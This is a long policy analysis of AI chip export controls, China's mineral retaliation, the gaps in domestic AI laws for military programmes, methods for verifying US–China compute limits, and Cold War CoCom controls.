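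CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. Officials had reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers for training, but wanted them to give priority to Chinese processors for inference. Beijing thus lets in foreign chips for work where Chinese ones are weakest and keeps much of the remaining market for domestic suppliers. This is a serious problem for Huang's argument, because Chinese chipmakers get a protected market even when Washington permits sales.

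Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. The price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China roughly tripled in a year, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered millions of less powerful Nvidia cards that US rules allow. If Beijing left these companies alone, they might well become as dependent as Huang hopes, but it steers them and can accept slower AI development for a while to build up a domestic supplier.

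Managed sales are also difficult in practice because chipmakers discontinue old products. Nvidia's acting chief executive said in November 2026 that the company no longer shipped the H200 anywhere, according to Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*. To keep China dependent, Washington would have to approve a newer chip every few years.

### Retaliation

A state can retaliate with controls of its own if other countries depend on its exports. China refines most of the world's rare earths, 17 metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, electronics and weapons. It is also a large supplier of drug ingredients, which could give it similar leverage, but its main measures between late 2024 and 2026 concerned minerals and industrial goods.

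| Date | What China did | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightened reviews of graphite exports | On hold until 27 January 2027, but a ban on sales to US military users remains |
| April 2025 | Required export licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 | Added five rare earths and some battery and diamond products, and extended its controls to foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

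Many observers saw China's December 2024 ban on critical mineral exports as retaliation for new US chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The April 2025 licences followed Trump's tariffs, so the chip controls account for only part of China's restrictions. The October measures copied the way Washington applies its chip rules to goods made abroad, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

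China won concessions with these measures. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea in late October 2025, Beijing paused the newest restrictions for a year and agreed to issue general licences for several minerals. In return, Washington kept some tariffs on hold, including an extra 100 per cent planned for November 2025, according to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026). Washington also suspended for a year a new rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. China thus got an export control suspended without smuggling or building anything. Beijing threatened further countermeasures in November 2026 over the remote-access rule, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'*.

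China's retaliatory mineral controls can backfire too. If chip controls drive China to build substitutes, mineral controls should drive its customers to do the same. US officials are already urging other countries to find suppliers outside China.

### What would change sceptics' minds

Brookings's case for looser controls has the clearest test, because it would fail if superintelligence were close. CSIS says that controls matter only while the United States and its allies have technology that China wants and needs, so if Chinese chips stayed far behind for many years, controls would look like much more than a stopgap. Chatham House expects developers to get round any single point of control, so a chip control that held for years without other controls to support it would count against that view.

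Huang's position is harder to test. He accepts that the government should refuse some sales, but he does not say which in the published excerpts from his December remarks to Congress, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Says US Government Never Warned Him*. His claim in May 2026 that China has "all the chips they need", reported in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*, is hard to reconcile with the tripled price of H200 servers. The most useful evidence would be how fast Huawei grew if Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's older chips freely. If its growth did not slow, the sales would not be slowing China's drive for self-sufficiency, and the main security argument for them would fail. Beijing's import limits have so far prevented that test.

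## The case that domestic regulation binds companies and leaves state programmes free

Many American politicians and AI companies argue that domestic regulation slows only the private companies that obey it, while state programmes carry on as before. Their argument depends partly on what the laws cover and partly on how much those laws slow anyone down.

### How a rule gets hold of a company

Domestic regulation needs four things to bind a company: an identifiable developer, a duty, a regulator with the power to inspect the developer, and a penalty large enough to deter it from violations. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models provide all four.

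Under the EU AI Act, a provider is a developer that places its model on the market. *Article 2* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines this as making a model available in the EU for the first time. A provider may be based anywhere, so the Act covers Alibaba if it offers its models in the EU, just as it covers OpenAI.

Most providers must document how they built their model, give information to companies that build products on it, and publish a summary of its training data. If training exceeded the Act's compute threshold, the provider must also notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, and protect it against theft.

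Only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces these duties, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act*. If a panel of independent experts suspects that a model poses a systemic risk, it can alert the office. The Commission can then demand documents and test the model.

The penalty is a fine, and the European Commission's *Article 101*, a consolidated text from July 2026, sets its upper limit:

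maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × T and €15 million

The European Commission can fine an AI model provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules, withholding or falsifying information, ignoring a measure it has requested, or refusing access to the model. A company gains little by refusing access, because the maximum fine is the same as for the breach it might hide. The company can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

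### The same rule in a ministry laboratory

Suppose the defence ministry of an EU country trains an equally large model in its own laboratory to find weaknesses in foreign computer networks. The Act's definition of a provider, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*, includes a "public authority, agency or other body", so a ministry that put a model on the market would be a provider. But this laboratory has no product on the market. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the Act also excludes research and development before release, and a separate clause excludes military and security uses outright.

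Even if lawmakers removed all these limits, the AI Office would have to learn that the secret model existed, and the EU treaties let a government withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

Even if the office found the model, it would have few effective penalties to threaten the laboratory with. A ministry has no turnover, so the fine could not exceed €15 million. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected frontier training runs to cost billions of dollars and later tens of billions. A €15 million fine would add 1.5 per cent to the cost of a billion-euro project. An order to withdraw the model from the market would have no effect on a laboratory that does not sell anything.

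The EU is unusual in having an enforcer that does not answer to the same government as the ministry. In the United States and China, the regulator and the armed forces answer to the same national leadership, which may not want its own projects investigated.

A regulator has more power over a company that the state funds or steers than over the state's own programmes, but the state can offset a fine with a larger subsidy or move the most sensitive work into a project the law does not cover.

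### What the laws leave out

The EU AI Act's exclusion widened during negotiations. The Commission's original proposal left out only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", as quoted in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a paper from ECNL, a civil-society group that wanted the scope clarified. The final text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, keeps the word "exclusively" but adds defence and national security to the excluded purposes. It applies whatever kind of organisation does the work, so it covers private contractors as well as army laboratories. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for military and defence uses, but no international body inspects military AI as the AI Office can inspect commercial models.

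Other laws leave out state work by different routes.

| Law | What it covers | What happens to state work |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | AI systems and general-purpose models on the EU market | Excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Use of AI by public authorities and by private actors working for them; each party decides how to address other private activity | Lets parties exempt work that protects their national security interests, and leaves out national defence altogether |
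| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Exclude research, development and use that involve no service to the public |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Does not count lawful federal activity as a source of catastrophic risk; the revenue test spares a laboratory that sells nothing |
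| New York's RAISE Act (2025, in force from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, with a similar revenue test | The revenue test again spares a laboratory that sells nothing |

The Council of Europe convention's exemption is the most striking, because the convention is a human rights treaty aimed mainly at governments. Exempt work must still respect international human rights law, but the convention itself imposes no further duty on it. China's measures need no military exemption, because they do not cover a military institute that offers no public service. The two American laws are state laws, and states have little power to regulate the federal government. The laws' penalties are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the heaviest duties.

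The word "exclusively" narrows the EU exclusion. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out that a system used for both national security and ordinary policing must still comply with the Act. The EU's Court of Justice also held, in a 2020 case on data retention, that the national security exception in EU law covers only purely governmental activity, so EU law can still apply when a state makes private companies do the work. Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act's exclusion may conflict with that ruling because it also covers private companies, and that a future judgment could therefore narrow it. Governments might also interpret the exclusion more broadly, and she cites their use of national security to avoid EU scrutiny over the Pegasus spyware.

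The exclusion also refers to AI systems, while the duties for general-purpose models apply to the underlying model. A company that sold a model only to a defence ministry might therefore still owe those duties, though the text leaves this unclear. The ministry's own laboratory would not owe them under either reading.

### The claim that only the obedient slow down

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects and rebuts statements of this view. Senator Ted Cruz said the United States should beat China by innovating faster and should not burden its developers with European-style rules. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote in January 2025 that Joe Biden's executive order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI laws made by US states. Supporters said the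 ban was necessary to win the race with China, but it did not become law.

These statements rest on the argument that a safety rule takes up a laboratory's time and money. A rival state can spare its own programme that delay and expense, so it gains ground every month. If the first country to reach the most powerful AI gains a decisive advantage, the lost ground matters more than the harm the rule prevents. On this reasoning, a government should get ahead first and regulate later.

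Sacks was wrong about Chinese companies. China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since August 2023, including security assessments and filings with the regulator. According to research cited by Abiri, Baidu waited about six months for the assessment of its chatbot, ERNIE Bot. Beijing softened the rules before adopting them, dropping a plan to license every service in advance, but it kept strict controls on content. The argument is stronger when the rival is a state programme, because China's measures do not cover research that provides no service to the public.

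The scope clauses show that the rules mostly do not cover state programmes, but they are not evidence that the rules slow companies enough to change which country leads.

### Why rules need not cost the lead

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the policy of giving up safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if three assumptions hold, and he disputes all of them: that a lead gained through deregulation lasts, that safety rules slow laboratories significantly, and that developing the technology first without safeguards makes a country safer overall.

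Leads in AI have been short-lived. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes this to how quickly knowledge spreads. Developers publish model weights, researchers change jobs, and the cost of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in about two years. If rivals catch up within months, a country that drops its safety rules takes on lasting risks for an advantage it will soon lose.

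These figures probably overstate how close the two countries were. Abiri also cites MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. But the best American models were already near the top of that test, so they had little room to stay ahead. Abiri concedes that giving up the rules might be rational if even a year's superiority brought decisive strategic benefits. A short lead can also be an argument against the rules, because a rule that delays a company by six months, as China's did Baidu, could erase the lead.

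The case therefore depends heavily on how long the delay is, and Abiri argues that good rules cause little or none. Britain's financial regulator lets firms test new products under supervision, and it authorised those firms in 40 per cent less time than usual. In the United States, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress introduced fees to fund reviews and further reforms followed. IBM reported that common standards for recording where data came from cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58 per cent. Abiri accepts that bad rules do damage, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

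This evidence shows that regulators can make reviews faster and more predictable, but not that a laboratory under review moves faster than one that faces no review. None of the examples involves training a frontier model, and IBM's gain came from its own data management, not from a legal duty.

Belfield argues more directly that the burden would be small. A compute threshold limits the duties to a few very large companies, each of which trains a frontier model only once or twice a year. These companies already assess risks before such an expensive run, so sharing the assessment with a government adds little work. Belfield expects compliance costs to be a small fraction of development costs, but gives no estimate.

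Delay may matter more than money, and its effect depends on when the check takes place. If a regulator takes two months to review each finished model while the company trains the next one, every release comes two months late, but the delay does not grow. If the company must instead wait two months for approval before each training run, with its chips idle, the delays add up, and the company is six months behind after three generations of models. Belfield's proposals include both kinds of check. A company could avoid most of the second delay by applying early, but only if it knew in time what it wanted to train.

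Finally, Abiri argues that a state harms itself by letting companies develop powerful AI without safeguards. In the near term, cheap models help foreign propagandists and criminals attack its citizens, and Abiri argues that governments need domestic rules to make platforms label synthetic media or answer for foreseeable harm. Over the next few years, models could help more people make biological weapons, and deregulation removes the testing that might catch this danger. In the longer term, a state might deploy a system that nobody can control or recall.

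A rival can also steal what an unregulated laboratory develops. Belfield cites a RAND scale with five levels of security for model weights, and wrote in 2024 that no company met the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees but not a hostile state. If a rival can copy a model soon after its developer finishes it, the developer's speed helps both countries. A rule requiring laboratories to protect their weights may therefore do more to preserve a lead than deregulation would.

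This is the most convincing part of the reply, but it supports some rules much better than others. Security duties and tests for dangerous biological knowledge protect the country that adopts them, but long forms that nobody reads do not. Domestic rules also cannot stop a foreign attacker from using an open-weight model published elsewhere. Even if Abiri is right about all three points, none of them extends the law to military laboratories that it does not already cover.

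### Reaching the state through its suppliers

States often rely on private laboratories for their best AI, so duties imposed on companies may indirectly affect state work. Vogiatzoglou notes that national security agencies may lack the money and skills to develop AI systems without industry's help. Commercial providers typically develop useful AI first, and the armed forces adopt it later.

Civilian regulation reaches state programmes most directly through procurement. When an army buys a version of a commercial model, the developer has already tested and documented the base model under civilian law. Vogiatzoglou argues that a developer selling to both markets would have to build one system that complies with the AI Act and another that does not, and that this may not be profitable. But a defence ministry can pay enough to make it profitable, and the second system may need only some further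 training to remove the safeguards. Civilian rules would then cover the base model but not the changes that make it most dangerous.

Auditors could also detect state work in commercial data centres. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not respond in time, it may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which makes the method more acceptable for secret work. A government could still exempt its own projects from the audit or run them in its own data centre.

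Security duties are the easiest to extend to state work, because the state itself fears theft. Belfield expects companies to need help from their countries' intelligence agencies to reach the highest levels of protection. That help makes a laboratory safer, but it can also give the agencies more influence over it.

Staff can carry civilian standards into government projects, especially if the same engineers work on both civilian and government projects. They can also object or report wrongdoing. California's SB 53 protects some employees who warn about catastrophic risks, but secrecy laws restrict what they can reveal about classified work. Companies' voluntary promises are easier to reverse than laws. After staff protests, Google pledged in 2018 not to use AI for weapons, but it had dropped the pledge by early 2025.

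Belfield would replace fines with a rule that companies can accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. Denying a company chips would be a stronger penalty because it would stop the next training run, even if the state would have paid the company's fines. But a government that controls access to chips is unlikely to deny them to its own priority project.

### The United States and China compared

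The indirect route, regulating the companies that supply the state, works better in the United States. Private companies build the country's frontier models, and the government depends on them as a customer. These companies also have other customers, shareholders and some freedom to refuse a contract. Legal duties on their base models can therefore improve what the armed forces buy.

Those duties are limited, however. Since Trump revoked Biden's executive order, most of the binding safety rules for frontier models have come from states such as California and New York. Abiri reports that Google asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models, and that OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead of a patchwork of state rules. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the indirect route would consist of little more than contracts and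 company policy. Washington can also use its power over the companies for its own ends, as when it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. Its dependence on the companies is partly a choice, since it could pay for its own laboratory.

Beijing also relies on private companies for many of the country's best models, so its rules could in principle reach state work in the same way. But China's rules for AI services offered to the public are largely about political content, such as the requirement to uphold "core socialist values". A military buyer would get a model that avoids forbidden topics, which does little to limit what the armed forces can do with it. Chinese companies are also much less able than American ones to refuse state requests. Because internal debates are secret, outsiders have to infer Beijing's intentions from public statements and changes to the rules,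 as Abiri acknowledges.

Foreign regulators have some power over Chinese companies that sell abroad. If Alibaba offers a large model in the EU, the Commission can demand documents about the model and access to it. This could give outsiders a rare look at a base model that Chinese state bodies also use. Alibaba could avoid these demands by leaving the EU market, and Beijing could order it to leave. China's domestic regulation gives the state more control over its companies but gives people outside the state little power over the government.

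## The case that only mutual, verified limits can bind state programmes

Domestic rules rarely reach a state's own laboratories, so advocates of arms control look to limits that rival governments accept together and can check. Belfield has designed institutions for such limits. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how the United States and China could verify a deal if each expected the other to cheat.

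### A choice between restraint and racing

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to hold back from the largest training runs or to race ahead. The illustrative numbers below show how much each state values each outcome, with A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

State A does better by racing, whether or not state B races. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to hold back does not solve it, because each state still gains by breaking the promise.

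Verification changes the payoff from cheating. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, early enough for its rival to start racing too. The cheat gets 1 if caught and 4 if not, so on average it gets 4 − 3p. An honest state gets 3. Cheating therefore stops paying once p exceeds one third. More generally, if T is the payoff from racing alone, R from mutual restraint and P from a mutual race, the agreement holds when:

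p > (T − R) / (T − P)

Penalties lower the detection rate needed to deter cheating. If a caught cheat also lost imported chips worth 2 points to it, a rate above 20 per cent would be enough. The required rate rises with the value of winning. If racing alone were worth 10 points, because the winner expected permanent dominance, inspectors would have to catch more than 78 per cent of cheats. False alarms also raise the required rate. If one honest state in ten were wrongly accused and the deal then collapsed, the rate in the original example would rise from 33 to 40 per cent.

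No inspection system helps if one state prefers an open race to mutual restraint. A country that is sure of its lead and not much afraid of the technology may well prefer the race.

### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield starts from domestic regulation, including advance approval of large training runs. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would harmonise these national rules and monitor whether states comply. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI. Belfield expects it to grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, which would test models first and try out data centre inspections later.

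A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would supply the incentive by allowing only states whose regulation the agency had certified to import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique identity in a register, and auditors would later track its ownership. The last institution is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and their companies would train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the final phase.

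Chip supply gives states a reason to join and not to cheat, because a state that accepts inspection can buy chips and one that expels the inspectors loses access to the next generation. Belfield thinks this could work better for chips than for nuclear materials. Each dual-use product covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the nuclear export-control body, has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

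The reward works only if China can actually get it. Washington already denies China its best chips whatever Beijing does about safety, so it would have to promise to relax the controls in exchange for inspections. The sanction would also hurt China far more than the United States, whose companies design the chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is similarly unequal, since it recognises five nuclear-armed states and requires all its other members to give up the weapons. Belfield also assumes that better models will keep needing more compute, and accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if they did not.

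### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Hidden sites may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many places, but only a few suppliers make the chips. Inspectors would count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to check that none left, and could start this at once if governments let them in.

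Chips could also report their location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show the farthest it could be from each server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of less than 10 milliseconds places the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key. A state that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so the method needs chips that resist tampering.

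Small gaps in a chip register could matter a great deal. If 1 per cent of 10 million registered H100s were unaccounted for, a secret site could hold 100,000. Those chips could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed, roughly thirty times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to establish that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a data centre records its work, inspectors verify part of the record, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors could account for 95 per cent of them, the rest would allow about 5 × 10^23 operations, far below the EU threshold. But about twenty such sites working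 together could reach the threshold within the month.

To verify the records, inspectors could rerun some of the work in a data centre that both governments trust. No such data centre exists yet. Inspectors could also infer the work from power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that software achieved 95 per cent accuracy in recognising AI training across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Even without disguise, false alarms could outnumber correct detections. If 10 of 1,000 jobs were forbidden training runs and the software had a 5 per cent error rate on both kinds of job, it would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about fifty others.

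Power use reveals large sites better than small ones. BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training. Belfield describes a possible 2030 data centre that would draw 5 gigawatts, more than 30,000 times as much. Infrared cameras can detect the heat of an undeclared data centre, but neither heat nor power use alone distinguishes AI training from other computing, such as climate simulation.

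Limits on network connections prevent groups of chips from efficiently joining a larger training run. Inspectors might let 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but allow only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still send text to users, which takes little data, but joining a larger training run would take far more.

The most ambitious method is a meter inside each chip. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks that would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100 and stop the chip once it had used its authorised allowance. Nvidia's chips already have performance counters, but these are designed for debugging, and a state could interfere with them through the chip's firmware. Scher and Thiergart think that one kind of secure add-on processor could be ready for existing chips in under two years, while Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years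 for development and another 4 years for wide deployment.

| Method | What it detects or prevents | Maturity | Effect on a secret state site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chips missing from their declared owner | Needs cooperation more than new technology | Misses unregistered stocks and secret domestic production |
| Inspections and cameras | Undeclared or missing chips at known sites | Usable now, with access | Little, unless other evidence leads inspectors there |
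| Location checks | Chips moved to another region | Needs more secure chips | An offline chip reveals no location, though its silence is suspicious |
| Cloud records and software that recognises training | Training on commercial providers' chips | Usable now with cooperative providers | Do not cover a state's own data centres |
| Power and heat | Large computing sites | Usable now for rough detection | May reveal a very large site but not its purpose |
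| Network limits | Prevent joint training across groups of chips | Needs small changes to existing technology | None on chips that inspectors never reach |
| On-chip meters | Total computation on each chip | Needs years of research and deployment | Miss older chips and depend on resistance to tampering |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden work and false declarations | Well established in other fields | May expose the site if staff are willing to talk |

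Governments could also test each other's models inside a secure part of the chip that runs only code both sides have approved. This might show that a declared model was safe without revealing its weights, but it would not uncover undeclared models.

Ansari concludes that the hardware tools a treaty needs most are the least mature, and proposes a more modest standard, borrowed from nuclear inspection, that tampering should leave evidence even if it can't be prevented. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic. They think verification is probably feasible even at short notice, because physical access can make up for much of the missing technology. But governments would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most sensitive sites.

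### Why biology is harder to check

Most of these methods have no good equivalent in biology. A weapons laboratory can be small, use little electricity and need no unusual network connection. Many companies make fermenters, and drug and food companies use them every day. Microbes also reproduce, so inspectors cannot count them as they would count chips. A state could declare every vial and grow more after the inspectors left. Whistleblowers are still useful, because even a small secret laboratory needs staff.

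The Biological Weapons Convention makes inspection even harder because it bans agents only when they lack a peaceful justification. The same culture of anthrax can be lawful in vaccine research and unlawful in a weapons programme, so inspectors have to judge a government's purpose as well as the materials they find. Samples could reveal an undeclared microbe, but companies worry that inspectors would also learn their trade secrets.

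Governments left inspections out of the treaty partly because they saw little need for them. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and many military planners considered the weapons unreliable. Negotiators thought a cheat would gain little, so even a weak chance of detection seemed acceptable. Moscow also opposed intrusive inspections. The Soviet Union then built a huge secret programme, so it evidently valued the weapons more than the negotiators had assumed. A party that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

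When the United States rejected the draft inspection protocol in 2001, it argued that inspections would not reliably catch cheats but would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating harder. Both sides can cite Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors with exceptionally wide access needed about four years to get Baghdad to admit that it had run an offensive biological programme. They succeeded, but only after Iraq had lost a war, and no major power would accept inspections on those terms.

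### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In September officials held the first US–China AI dialogue of Trump's second term as part of trade negotiations. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. At a summit in Washington that month the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold another exchange by November.

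Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

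Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

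Trump also said he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not explain what they would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply. At the summit in Shenzhen that week, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. On 24 November, Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system.

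None of these announcements limits what either state may build. The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it relies on each government to volunteer information, which it would be least willing to do about an accident in a secret programme. The military understanding covers how armed forces use AI, not how they develop it. Compliance would also be hard to verify, since an outsider cannot easily tell whether a person made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

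### Why sceptics doubt a deal

Distrust is the most obvious obstacle. Advocates reply that verification is meant for rivals who distrust each other, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to inspect each other's missile sites. But those inspectors counted missiles, while AI inspectors would enter data centres holding commercial and military secrets, and each side might suspect the other of using inspections to spy.

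The leading country may also prefer to keep racing. Trump said in September that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If he believed what he said, better inspection would not change his mind. His November remark that AI "may be too super" suggests that fear of the technology could change it, but he has not yet offered to give anything up.

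Sunk investment is a further problem, because finished data centres make the next training run cheaper and give their owners good reason to oppose limits. When Trump announced the guardrails, he still wanted companies to build more data centres in the United States. China has spent heavily on its own chip industry, and under verified limits it would have to accept foreign scrutiny of factories it built to escape foreign control.

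Export controls may make talks harder. Washington restricted China's remote access to chips three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent's department was therefore tightening the controls while he led the AI talks. Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington would use information from inspections to find its next target. A chip register would create the same problem, because China would have to declare smuggled chips or begin the agreement by hiding them.

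The meeting went ahead anyway, and both leaders promised more cooperation on AI, so the controls have strained the talks without stopping them. Scher and Thiergart argue that controls can even help verification, because concentrating chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that have to take part. Washington could also offer to relax the controls as part of a deal, but that offer is worth less while Beijing limits imports of American chips.

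Delay may also weaken a deal. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread widely. If China could make enough advanced chips of its own by then, a register of foreign suppliers' chips would miss much of its computing power, and the threat to cut off imports would no longer deter it from cheating.

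## What earlier controls did to determined state programmes

Western governments have tried since the late 1940s to deny rival states computers, nuclear equipment and other sensitive technology. The results are an imperfect test of the competing views. Historians can often establish what a state bought, stole or built, and when, but not how soon it would have succeeded without the controls. Most estimates of delay are therefore informed guesses, sometimes by officials with a stake in the answer.

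### CoCom and the Soviet computer lag

CoCom, the Western allies' export-control committee for the Soviet bloc, rested on an informal agreement and lasted from 1949 to 1994. Its members drew up lists of banned goods, including computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools, and had to decide unanimously. Bown (2023) explains that agreement was easy at first, because Europe and Japan were recovering from the war and depended on American aid. By the 1980s they had leading manufacturers of their own, and the United States wanted to ban more than they did.

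Moscow worked hard to get controlled goods anyway. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for China policy, the KGB set up a directorate for acquiring Western technology in 1963. By the early 1980s it had about 1,000 agents on this work, who bribed customs officials and created dummy companies. The US National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 study whose panel saw classified intelligence, drew on Soviet documents that the French had obtained in 1981. These put the acquisition budget for 1980 at well over $1 billion. By the Soviets' own estimate, about 70 per cent of the Western items they sought and eventually got were under some form of export control. The controls clearly failed in many cases, but this figure doesn't show how often, because it excludes the items that Soviet buyers sought and never got.

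A few machines could matter more than thousands of finished products. The panel called machines "keystone equipment" if they helped a factory make large quantities of other hardware. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, sold the Soviets advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Takshashila Institution's *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) reports that nine machines, worth $17 million, cut the range at which the US Navy could detect Soviet submarines from a hundred miles to about five, and that the Pentagon expected to spend $30 billion to compensate. In these figures, the whole change is attributed to the machines, although Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before the machines arrived. Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered after learning that French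 firms were already selling similar equipment.

Officials disagreed about how much time the controls gained. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export-control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. If so, Soviet engineers covered about 16 years of American progress in ten years. That is hard to reconcile with the National Academies panel's finding that the Soviet Union was 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technology and did not appear to be closing the gap.

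The Pentagon also wanted tighter controls, so it had reason to stress the losses. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's claim that Western technology advanced 5,000 Soviet projects a year. By his figures, the technology eliminated or significantly shortened research stages in only 27 per cent of them, or about 1,350.

The Soviet Union clearly lagged in computing. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* forecast no Soviet supercomputer before 1985, nine years after an American company delivered the first commercial one. It is disputed whether export controls or the Soviet system caused the lag.

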